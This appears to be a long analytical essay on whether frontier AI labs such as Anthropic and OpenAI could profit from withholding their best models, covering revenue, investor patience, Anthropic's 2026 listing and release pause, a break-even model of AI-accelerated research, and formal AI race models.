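Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, suggested in July 2026 that labs might sell only products built on their best models. He expects competition to push down the price of models sold by the token, and profits to go to the companies with the best products and the computing power to run them. He thinks labs have an opportunity because established software firms are struggling with old products and rigid organisations. Anthropic has moved in this direction with Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has done so with a ChatGPT "superapp" that includes its coding tool.

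If Anthropic lost all its revenue from enterprises that pay by use, the remaining 20% would be about $14 billion a year, a fifth of its computing bill. The actual loss would be smaller, since some of those enterprises pay by use for products such as Claude Code. In June, a forecaster at FutureSearch expected Claude Code alone to reach about $21 billion a year in revenue. New products could add revenue, but they would take time to build and sell.

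To protect the model, a product must also limit what users can do with it. A design tool can hide the model fairly well, but a coding agent that carries out any task a programmer gives it is close to a release, because rivals could use it for their own research or train their models on its answers. If a rival released a better model through its API, every software company that the lab had cut off could build a competing product on that model.

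Serving a few chosen partners would give away less, but it would raise very little unless each paid a very large sum. In November, Aschenbrenner's fund was spending about $18 million a year on Claude. If 150 partners, about as many as Anthropic added to Project Glasswing, each spent that much, the lab would earn $2.7 billion, or 4% of next year's computing bill. Covering the whole bill would take more than 3,900 such customers, so many that the lab would hardly be withholding the model.

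Aschenbrenner expects spending like this to spread. He calculates that 50,000 people would bring in $1 trillion a year if each used $20 million worth of Claude, which they might do by directing hundreds of agents each. At that level of spending, a few hundred partners could matter a great deal, particularly if some were governments or banks. A cloud company might pay in chips. But each partner would have a lot of bargaining power and could demand a lower price or leave as soon as a rival offered something better.

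The lab could also use the model to trade on financial markets instead of selling it to customers. Trading firms worldwide earn perhaps $200 billion a year from trading, and a lab would need about a third of that to pay its computing bill. If it staked all its savings, it would need a return of about 30% every year and would be risking the money it needed for chips.

Aschenbrenner's fund shows how badly trading can go. It uses Claude heavily and is run by someone who follows AI closely, but it lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, after both its bets on AI companies and its hedges failed. It was using models that anyone can buy, so its losses are weak evidence of what a much better private model could do. Even a very good model would be limited, though, because large trades move prices and reduce the advantage behind them. If a rival released a model as good as the lab's private one, every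 trading firm could rent it, and most of the profit would probably disappear.

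## How long would investors wait?

Investors would probably tolerate a year or two of lower sales from a lab that already has their money, but only a few months from one that needs more. Anthropic could operate on its cash reserves for almost two years, whatever its shareholders thought. OpenAI would have to keep persuading new investors to fund it while its rivals sold better models. Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller company, raised about $3 billion before it had a product, but that would pay for less than two months of Anthropic's computing at its spring 2026 rate.

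### What investors would have to believe

An investor in a lab that sells less than it could has to believe that the lab's private model is ahead, that rivals won't catch up before the lab profits from it, and that shareholders will get a fair part of the profits.

A simple calculation shows how these beliefs combine. Let *p* be the chance that the lead is real and lasts, *s* the fraction of the lab's eventual value that today's shareholders keep, *r* the yearly return they want, and *T* the number of years they wait. If their shares would otherwise end up worthless, the lab's value must grow by a factor of at least

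(1 + r)^T / (p × s).

With invented values of a 50% chance, a 70% share, a 20% annual return and a two-year wait, the lab's value has to grow 1.44/0.35 ≈ 4.1 times. Doubling the wait to four years raises that to 5.9 times. Cutting the chance to 20% instead, while keeping the two-year wait, raises it to 10.3 times. So an investor might accept a long wait more readily than poor evidence that the lab is ahead.

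The formula assumes that failure leaves shareholders with nothing, which is too pessimistic because a lab that fails to pull ahead can still sell the model it has withheld. If shareholders were left with 60% of their money, the lab's value would have to grow only about 3.3 times in the two-year example.

### Evidence from a model nobody can buy

Investors can normally learn a lot about how good a lab's models are from its sales, without testing the models themselves, because business customers compare models all the time and can switch. A lab that withholds its best model gives up this evidence. Investors also find it harder to distinguish that lab from one whose new model was disappointing, since both could say they were keeping their new model for research.

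Demonstrations of a private model can help persuade investors to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used private models to solve famous mathematical problems, and a computer can check a proof, so no one has to trust the lab. But a lab chooses which successes to publish, and a proof doesn't show how much the model costs to run or how much faster it makes the lab's research.

A lab can show investors far more in a private briefing, but some of those investors may be rivals. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, explains that strategic business partners hold most of a class of shares that normally carry no vote. Two of its investors, Amazon and Microsoft, develop their own AI models. A stock market listing also makes briefings harder. US disclosure rules generally bar a listed company from giving important information to selected investors unless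 they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who agree usually can't trade on what they learn.

Confidential documents also leak. Leopold Aschenbrenner's November letter to his fund's investors contained figures on how the leading labs work. Anthropic's agents were running for 19 hours for every hour its researchers worked, according to 晓静. OpenAI's were running for about eight workdays per human workday, up from the 3.1 it had reported for mid-August. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) recounts that a stock analyst soon posted the whole letter online.

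An outside evaluator could examine the private evidence and publish only a conclusion. METR did roughly this at Anthropic, and even with the redactions its assessment is probably the best public evidence of what goes on inside a leading lab. An investor would also want to know how far ahead of OpenAI or Google the company was, which an evaluator can't find out by visiting one lab.

Labs don't always answer investors' questions, even about ordinary sales. When Brad Gerstner, an OpenAI investor, asked about revenue projections, Sam Altman offered to help find a buyer for his shares, according to Axios. A chief executive can answer that way while other people are eager to buy shares, but it would be riskier at a lab with falling sales and a model nobody outside could try.

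### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no other products along the way, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distract them.

That September, with about ten employees, the company raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. On paper, the first investors' shares were worth about six times as much as they had been seven months earlier. The company had no sales or public test results, so investors were presumably relying on Sutskever's reputation and what he told them in private.

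Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over as chief executive. In November 2025 the company still had no product.

That month, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan. He said it might change because progress could take a long time and because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. He guessed that an AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which is longer than most investment funds like to wait.

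He also argued that his company was at less of a disadvantage than it looked, because larger labs spend much of their money on serving customers and on staff who build and sell products. This is partly right, but Anthropic's later accounts show that it spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than three times what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

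Safe Superintelligence's investors agreed from the start to wait, and the company had no existing sales to give up. A large fund can also afford to lose a few hundred million dollars on a long shot. But Anthropic's computing bill for the next year is more than 20 times everything Safe Superintelligence had raised by late 2025. Few investors could cover that bill based on one researcher's reputation, and waiting would leave customers who already pay Anthropic $68 billion a year without its best model.

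### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its board can therefore defend a costly decision to hold back a dangerous model, but would have a harder time using the same purpose to defend secretly trying to outrun its rivals.

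Shareholders who disagreed could do little. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, summarizes this as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many employees own shares, so they might object to a long fall in the price.

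The structure protects a decision to withhold a model, but it also means shareholders couldn't force Anthropic to pay them if it became enormously valuable. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus includes a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends". Without dividends, shareholders can for now profit only by selling their shares at a higher price, and the buyer would also need to believe in the hidden model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public-benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

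The prospectus was more cautious about holding models back than Anthropic's safety essays were. Mowshowitz read it as saying the company would bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He thought it played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The prospectus did warn investors about the dangers of the technology itself, in a 69,800-word section on risks. Meta's had 15,600 words, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

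Private investors had already seen Anthropic withhold a model, Mythos Preview, in April. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company worth around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to list, but said it could pay off. Anthropic's valuation then rose so steeply that the company recorded a $72.4 billion accounting loss for the first half of the year, because it had issued notes that convert into shares and these became more expensive as the shares rose (filing quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). Sales were also soaring, so investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how they would have treated a lab that was losing customers while withholding a model.

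### The shares in November

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading began on November 19. The prices below for November 20 and 27 are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| November 2026 | Share price | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 19, close | Just over $97 | First day of trading; US share indexes hit seven-month lows |
| 20, close | About $89 | Investors sold AI shares in general |
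| 24, close | $81.91 | The price fell as low as $75.61 during the day |
| 27, close | About $91.50 | Last trading day before the announcement |
| 30, early trading | $98.85 | Anthropic announced that it was slowing down |

The first-day figure comes from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) describes the next day's fall, and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) describes the drop below the offer price.

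On November 30, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Parekh cites a Reuters report that put the early gain at about 8%.

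Investors didn't panic when Anthropic said it would hold back its next models, but it's hard to conclude more than that from one morning's trading. The shares had gained about 12% in the two trading days before the announcement, so a move of 7% or 8% was not unusual. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The company didn't confirm them and some experts dismissed them, but they may have made its private models seem more valuable. Amodei also called for laws that would slow his rivals, which shareholders might like for their own reasons.

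Anthropic also wasn't asking shareholders to accept lower sales in return for faster research. It said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, so the plan slowed its research as well as its releases. It also kept selling its existing models. Investors' patience would be better tested if a rival released a clearly stronger model during the pause. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe", and angry investors could make its earnings calls brutal.

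Anthropic's shareholders have shown that they care about growth. Mowshowitz estimates that prediction markets implied the company's value fell about 4% on news that its quarterly sales growth had slowed to 45%. He thinks the fall was small only because people already knew that Anthropic's models had been doing badly against OpenAI's.

### What impatient shareholders can do

When a shareholder sells, another investor pays for the shares, and Anthropic keeps the money it raised. So a falling share price can't by itself force the company to release a model. The price matters mostly when the company needs to raise more money, or when staff paid partly in shares start looking for other jobs. At $75.61 a share instead of $97, Anthropic would have to issue about 28% more shares to raise the same sum.

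Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the listing raised $81 billion, still the largest on record, while other reports put it above $100 billion. On the lower figure, Anthropic's savings would run out around August 2028 if it had no sales, a couple of months sooner than on the higher one. Kedrosky calculates that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest on its savings in the first half of 2026, more than its operating loss, though this income will shrink as it spends the cash.

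Anthropic might still not want to wait that long. It would have to raise more money from investors perhaps a year before its cash ran out, because a company with only a few months of cash left gets poor terms. If it stopped selling its best model at the start of 2027, shareholders would probably want to see some return by the end of that year. That could be a large jump in capability, a new product built on the model, or a release that put it far ahead of its rivals.

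### OpenAI needs new money sooner

OpenAI's investors have more power over it because it keeps raising money from them. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly has doubts about paying for future computing, and Axios links those doubts to reports that she and Altman disagreed about when to list the company's shares.

OpenAI had filed a confidential draft prospectus by June 2026. In October, Parekh wrote that people now expected the listing in 2027. A company that plans to list has a strong reason to sell its best model in the quarters beforehand, because the prospectus will include those results. After the listing, it has the cash to get through a weaker quarter. Anthropic announced its pause 11 days after its shares began trading, though Amodei gave safety as the reason and there's no sign that he had been waiting for the money.

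OpenAI had about $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about $7 billion, or about $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, according to figures from The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. By the third quarter the loss had risen to $1.35 per dollar of revenue, if the two figures use the same definitions. The $20 billion funding round that OpenAI has struggled to close would cover a little over five months of its planned cash use for 2026.

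Suppose OpenAI kept its best model private in 2027 and its sales stayed at their third-quarter level of $10 billion. It would take in $40 billion over the year instead of the $105 billion it expects. If it spent as planned, it would need about $92 billion in outside funding, even though it would owe Microsoft less in revenue share. The largest stock market listing ever raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay, and OpenAI would need more than that for a single year. It could save some money by serving fewer customers, but probably not enough to matter.

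Some investors may be more patient than others. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Unlike an ordinary fund, Microsoft can earn money from OpenAI's bills while it waits for its shares to pay off. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it would be among the first to complain if OpenAI kept its best model in-house.

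### Aschenbrenner's letter

The most optimistic case for investing in the labs comes from Aschenbrenner's letter of November 24. He expects 2027 to bring two to six years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three, and superintelligence to follow in 2028. He thinks algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

Aschenbrenner forecasts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. These dates deserve much less confidence than his account of the present. According to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), he describes the curve behind them as an assumption rather than a fit to data.

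He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, about seven times the present level. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. Investment firms generally expect it to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027. If Aschenbrenner is right and Anthropic brings in half of the trillion, its sales will be at least two and a half times what those firms expect. A simpler curve in his letter would give the two companies $6.3 trillion, which he cuts to about $2 trillion because businesses take time to adopt new tools.

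Aschenbrenner has a strong interest in the outcome. His fund's stake in Anthropic has gained about 14.8 times since he bought it in early 2025. Varun (2026) points out in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* that his wife, Avital Balwit, is Amodei's chief of staff and that he shares office space with Patel. Patel's prediction that labs will stop releasing their best models draws on an Aschenbrenner letter, so the two men's views aren't independent evidence.

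After losing 65% in the third quarter of 2026, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Varun puts its gain before the crash at 439%. An investor who put in $100 in January would have had $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the end of June would have had $35 by then. Both had backed the same beliefs about AI, but the later investor would have needed far more patience.

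The fund had borrowed to buy AI shares, and when the bets lost money it had to sell most of its public portfolio to Citadel, another investment firm. Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing. Investors who rely on loans may have to sell long before a lab's private lead pays off, even if they still expect it to.

His letter compares the leading labs to makers of jet engines, which can charge high prices because the companies downstream depend on them. His trillion dollars would come from businesses paying heavily for Claude and its rivals, so the letter does not argue for patience with a lab that stops selling. An investor who bought Anthropic's shares on that forecast would expect sales to rise about sixfold in little more than a year. If the company kept its best model in-house and sales stayed flat, that investor would need a different reason to keep the shares.

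## How large would the speedup have to be?

A lab that stops selling its best model can put more chips into research now, but will be able to buy fewer later. In the simple model below, this is worthwhile only if the lab reaches a decisive capability within about 13 months. A decisive capability is one that would let the first lab to reach it keep most of the gains, so its lost sales would no longer matter.

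AI would have to make research about twice as fast if that capability is three years of ordinary research away, and about seven times as fast if it is ten years away. Even then, withholding would bring the goal forward by less than a month.

### A break-even model

All the numbers in this model are illustrative. A lab's pace of progress is proportional to its research speedup, *s*, times the square root of its research compute. At a given speedup, a lab therefore needs four times the chips to double its pace.

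Two labs start out level, with the same number of chips. The releasing lab gives half of its compute to research, and its sales pay for new chips, so its total compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The withholding lab gives 85% to research, but its total compute stays fixed. Both labs use their best model in-house, so *s* multiplies the progress of both.

If the releasing lab starts with one unit of research compute, the withholding lab has 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 units. After *t* years,

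releasing lab's pace = s × 2.5^(t/2),

withholding lab's pace = s × 1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30 × s.

The withholding lab is 1.30 times as fast at the start. The releasing lab matches its speed when 2.5^t reaches 1.7, after about 7 months, but is still behind in total progress. Adding up each lab's pace over time gives

releasing lab's progress = s × (2.5^(t/2) − 1)/0.458,

withholding lab's progress = 1.30 × s × t,

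where 0.458 is half the natural logarithm of 2.5. The two totals are equal after 1.11 years, or about 13 months. By then each lab has made 1.45 × *s* years of progress, and the releasing lab pulls ahead.

Let *D* be the distance to the decisive capability, in years of progress without AI help at the releasing lab's starting research compute. The withholding lab gets there first only if *D* is less than 1.45 × *s*, so the break-even speedup is

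s = D/1.45.

A distance of 3 requires a speedup of about 2.1, and a distance of 10 requires about 6.9. METR's figures for Anthropic in October 2026 imply a speedup of about 1.8, slightly below the lower threshold, though the uncertainty range includes 2.1.

These distances are measured in years of research, not calendar years. Because its compute keeps growing, the releasing lab would cover 3 years of research in about 23 months even without help from AI.

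### Why faster research favours withholding

The speedup doesn't change the 7 months or the 13 months, because it multiplies both labs' progress. Those dates depend on how fast the releasing lab can add chips. Even if its researchers work seven times as fast, builders need the same number of months to finish a data centre and connect it to the grid. Lost revenue hurts the withholding lab mainly by leaving it with fewer chips a year or two later, and faster research lets the lab finish more work before then.

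The closest published parallel is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economist's paper mainly about the risk of catastrophe. It models how long labs take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, progress equals research productivity times the square root of research compute, and productivity rises tenfold along the way. A lab that gives half its compute to research, and whose total compute doubles every six months, takes 18 months. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also assumes that half of compute goes to capability research, with 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

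Gan shows that the comparison between two such labs doesn't depend on how steeply productivity rises. The labs are equally productive at any given level of capability, so the one that has built up more research capacity is always ahead. The 13-month limit therefore still applies if AI speeds up research increasingly as it improves. A lab with a rising speedup can check whether it would reach the goal within 13 months, without working out an average value of *s*.

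In Gan's example, cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays the finish from 18 months to only 22.1, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. By the same formula, raising the share to 85% would bring the finish forward to about 15 months if compute kept doubling every six months. But if the lab's compute stopped growing because it had given up sales, it would need about 24 months. A lab at the start of this period would therefore finish later by withholding its models, even though its research productivity was about to rise tenfold.

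### How much time withholding could save or cost

The table shows how long each lab would take in the break-even model.

| Distance | Speedup | Releasing lab | Withholding lab | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 | 13.7 months | 13.8 months | 3 days later |
| 3 years | 4 | 7.7 months | 6.9 months | 25 days sooner |
| 3 years | 8 | 4.2 months | 3.5 months | 21 days sooner |
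| 10 years | 2 | 31.2 months | 46.0 months | 15 months later |
| 10 years | 4 | 20.0 months | 23.0 months | 3 months later |
| 10 years | 8 | 11.9 months | 11.5 months | 11 days sooner |

Withholding saves at most 26 days, because a lab that is 30% faster for a few months doesn't get very far ahead, but the possible loss has no such limit. At a speedup of 4, a lab that cared only about its expected arrival date would need to be nearly 80% sure that the distance was 3 rather than 10 before it stopped selling.

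A lab could also switch policies, selling its best models while the goal was far off and withholding them near the end. In this model, the best time to stop selling is about 7 months before the lab would otherwise reach the goal, which saves the full 26 days. The lab would have to know how close it was to the goal, and nobody has much practice at judging that.

So the extra chips would decide a race only if the labs were within a few weeks of each other. They wouldn't change the outcome if either lab were five months ahead.

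### Changing the assumptions

The assumption that withholding stops all growth in compute is pessimistic, since a lab can keep selling older products. If those sales kept its compute growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the releasing lab would take about 14 months to match the withholding lab's speed, instead of 7. Savings and existing contracts could also pay for new chips for a while.

On the other hand, the assumption that withholding raises research from 50% of compute to 85% is generous, because research and in-house use already take more than 70% of Anthropic's compute, according to the leaked estimate. The releasing lab's compute might also grow faster than 2.5 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year.

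The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The savings rows assume that the withholding lab's compute grows 2.5 times in the first year and then stops growing.

| Assumption | Advantage gone after | Speedup needed, distance 3 | Speedup needed, distance 10 | Most time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 13 months | 2.1 | 6.9 | 26 days |
| Older products keep compute growing 1.6 times a year | 25 months | None | 2.8 | 45 days |
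| Savings pay for a year of normal growth | 31 months | None | 2.1 | 94 days |
| Releasing lab's compute grows 3.3 times a year | 10 months | 2.7 | 9.0 | 20 days |
| Research already has 70% of compute | 5 months | 6.5 | 22 | 4 days |
| Research already has 70%, and savings pay for a year of growth | 21 months | 1.1 | 3.6 | 31 days |

"None" means withholding would be the better strategy even if AI didn't speed up research at all. The break-even speedup depends heavily on how long a lab can keep buying chips without selling its best model. If the lab can pay for a year of normal growth from savings, the break-even speedup for the longer distance falls from 6.9 to 2.1.

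The last row probably comes closest to Anthropic, which has raised enough to pay its existing bills for about two years but has fairly few chips to take from customers. Its measured speedup is already above 1.1, so withholding might get it to a goal three research years away at most a month sooner, but would put its sales at risk.

### Leads and hidden gaps

The break-even model compares two choices for one lab. A real leading lab also has to consider how fast its rivals are going.

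Suppose the leader works at 2 times the old pace and its nearest rival at 1.4 times. If they start level, after a year the leader is ahead by 0.6 years, or 7.2 months, of old-pace progress. The rival would need 7.2/1.4 ≈ 5.1 months to reach the capability the leader has at that point, because it also works faster than the old pace. If the rival then sped up to 2 times the old pace, it would need only 3.6 months. A lead measured in time can therefore shrink as soon as a rival speeds up, before the rival has gained any ground.

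The extra chips a lab gains by withholding would add little to that lead. In the basic model, at a speedup of 2, a withholding lab is after a year less than one month of old-pace progress ahead of where it would have been if it had kept selling.

Denying the rival a useful tool could matter more than the chips. If the leader's released model raised the rival's pace from 1.4 to 1.6, the leader would gain 4.8 months in the year instead of 7.2. That 2.4-month difference is nearly three times what the leader would get from the chips. However, the 1.6 is an invented figure and may be too high for a close rival.

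A lab that withholds its models also hides part of its lead. If it works at double speed and releases models three months late, it hides six months of progress measured at the old pace. A leader that had gained 7.2 months would then look only 1.2 months ahead of a rival that released everything at once. If the rival also held its models back for three months, it would hide 4.2 months of progress, and the visible gap would be 5.4 months.

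A rival that knew the true gap might take more risks to close it. In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the faster, unsafe option. People playing a game may not behave like a company's board, but the result is a reason not to treat the rival's 1.4 as fixed.

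The old pace is also hard to use as a unit because it has not been constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found clear acceleration on three. On those three, models that write out their reasoning before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as models that don't. Three years of progress at the newer rate could therefore equal six to nine at the older one, so calling a capability "three years away" is ambiguous unless the rate is specified.

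### How far does computing power limit research?

The threshold barely depends on the assumption that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. If doubling research compute doubled the pace, the withholding lab would keep its advantage for 12.9 months. If doubling the pace took sixteen times the compute, the advantage would last 13.6 months. When chips matter more, the withholding lab gains more from its extra chips at the start but loses more later, when its rival has more chips.

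Computing power matters much more for whether a lab can reach the threshold. Under the Greenblatt formula that Kwa uses, a lab with the same chips would need its researchers to get nearly 4 times as much done to reach a speedup of 2.1, and about 34 times as much to reach 6.9.

Todd expects better-equipped researchers to speed up progress even less. He thinks that making them 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If the same relation held at larger values, researchers would have to be nearly 7 times as productive for a speedup of 2.1, and about 145 times as productive for a speedup of 6.9. There is little evidence for either formula at such extremes.

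*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version of the estimate, labour and compute are substitutes, so a lab with plenty of AI researchers could make up for having few chips. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are complements, so a lab with millions of AI researchers would soon run out of chips to test their ideas.

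Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this shortage one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more hardware. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that an experiment on a small model may reveal little about what works on a very large one. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and might get better at it.

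If small experiments are enough, a withholding lab could make a lot of progress on the chips it has. If they aren't, the releasing lab's new data centres matter much more, and both labs may be unable to reach a speedup of 7.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

*D* measures how much research remains, so it grows as ideas get harder to find. A capability that looks three years away on a chart might take ten years' worth of research if researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Better AI researchers counteract this by finding ideas faster, and experts disagree about which effect is stronger.

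The usual measure, called *r*, compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of its work. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps getting faster without more chips if *r* is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those values and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks.

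Other estimates are less favourable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a lab must quickly increase both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does with the same chips. The lab gets stuck if either falls behind. Humans have to do any tasks that AI can't, however many AI researchers the lab runs. If AI can do nearly everything but efficiency hardly improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

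Tadepalli estimates a return on efficiency of 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), barely above the required 1, and a return on capability of 3.45. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. The true chance may be lower because the model leaves out the chips that experiments need.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it is rising. Without self-sustaining acceleration, a lab can still have a speedup of 2 or more, but it would need more chips or people to keep getting faster.

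The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the pace of progress depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In some runs, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades and labs need more compute to reach superintelligence. One of the group's forecasters gives a 30% chance that AI will go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it will do so in less than three years.

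Even an enormous AI workforce may have to do some research steps one after another. A report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay runaway progress after AI automates research. Chan and colleagues mention training runs, which can take three months or more. A lab could fit only about four three-month runs, one after another, into the 13 months for which withholding helps. It would have to make very large gains with each new model, find ways to train faster, or keep improving a model it had already trained.

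Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives forecasts that fit the break-even model unusually well. They estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automates its own research, it makes more than three years of progress in under a year without extra hardware, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. Their years of progress include the effect of growing compute, so each contains somewhat more progress than a year of *D*.

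On those odds, a lab that had fully automated its research would probably reach a goal at distance 3 within the 13 months, but probably not one at distance 10. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had not fully automated its research.

### Would the first lab keep the gains?

The break-even model assumes that progress is a race with a finish line. If there is no finish line, or if the lab that comes second does nearly as well as the first, arriving 26 days early is worth very little.

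*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that a small lead would be enough. On this view, once AI does all the research, the pace depends only on who has the best AI, so whoever automates research first keeps pulling away. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overpower rivals using today's systems but not rivals only slightly behind. A decisive advantage may therefore require a large lead, which is hard to get. Both works are mainly about power between states. A company might need a smaller lead to make a lot of money, but it would also have to keep its customers when a rival caught up.

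In Gan's model of the possibilities in between, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

By the same formula, a 26-day head start would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to only 34.8%, so the prize would have to be worth about 70 times what the lab gave up by withholding its model. If the first lab to arrive always won, the same head start would raise its chance to 100%, and a prize worth 1.5 times what the lab gave up would be enough. A lab that withheld its model and arrived 15 months late would have a 14% chance under the formula and no chance if the first to arrive always won.

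Gan's figure of 1.08 is the value at which three competing labs would choose to put half their compute into research, not a measurement. If the prize depends half as strongly on arriving early, the labs put only 8% into research. If it depends twice as strongly, they put in 95% and the other 5% goes to safety, which leaves nothing for customers. Whether labs would stop serving customers therefore depends heavily on how sure they are that the first to arrive will keep the prize.

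Evidence from today's market is mixed on how easily customers switch developers. In revenue data from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the developer with the largest weekly revenue changed eleven times, which suggests that customers switch easily. But Anthropic led in 106 of 116 weeks, with between a third and two thirds of the revenue. Customers may behave quite differently if one lab's AI can do work that no other can.

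### What formal race models add

Researchers have studied AI races mathematically for more than a decade, usually to find out when competition makes developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the effort it puts into safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Teams earn nothing before the race ends, so they have no reason to release products.

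When the teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. If each team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, and safety runs from 0 to 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. By analogy, a leading lab could give up some of a long lead to sell its models, but not if a rival were close behind.

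Information about capability makes this race more dangerous. If there are two such teams and capability matters as much as safety, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67% when they know. Rivals learn from a release how capable a lab's models are, so Armstrong and colleagues' result might seem to support secrecy.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A new model earns money only after a fixed delay, when the firm deploys it and the rival first sees it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can hold each other to a slower pace only if the delay is short enough.

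The two results differ because the teams in the older model choose only once, whereas the firms in the newer one can punish a rival that stops cooperating. The newer model fits AI labs better because they release AI models repeatedly and watch one another closely. But its delay is fixed, so it can't show when a lab would choose a longer one.

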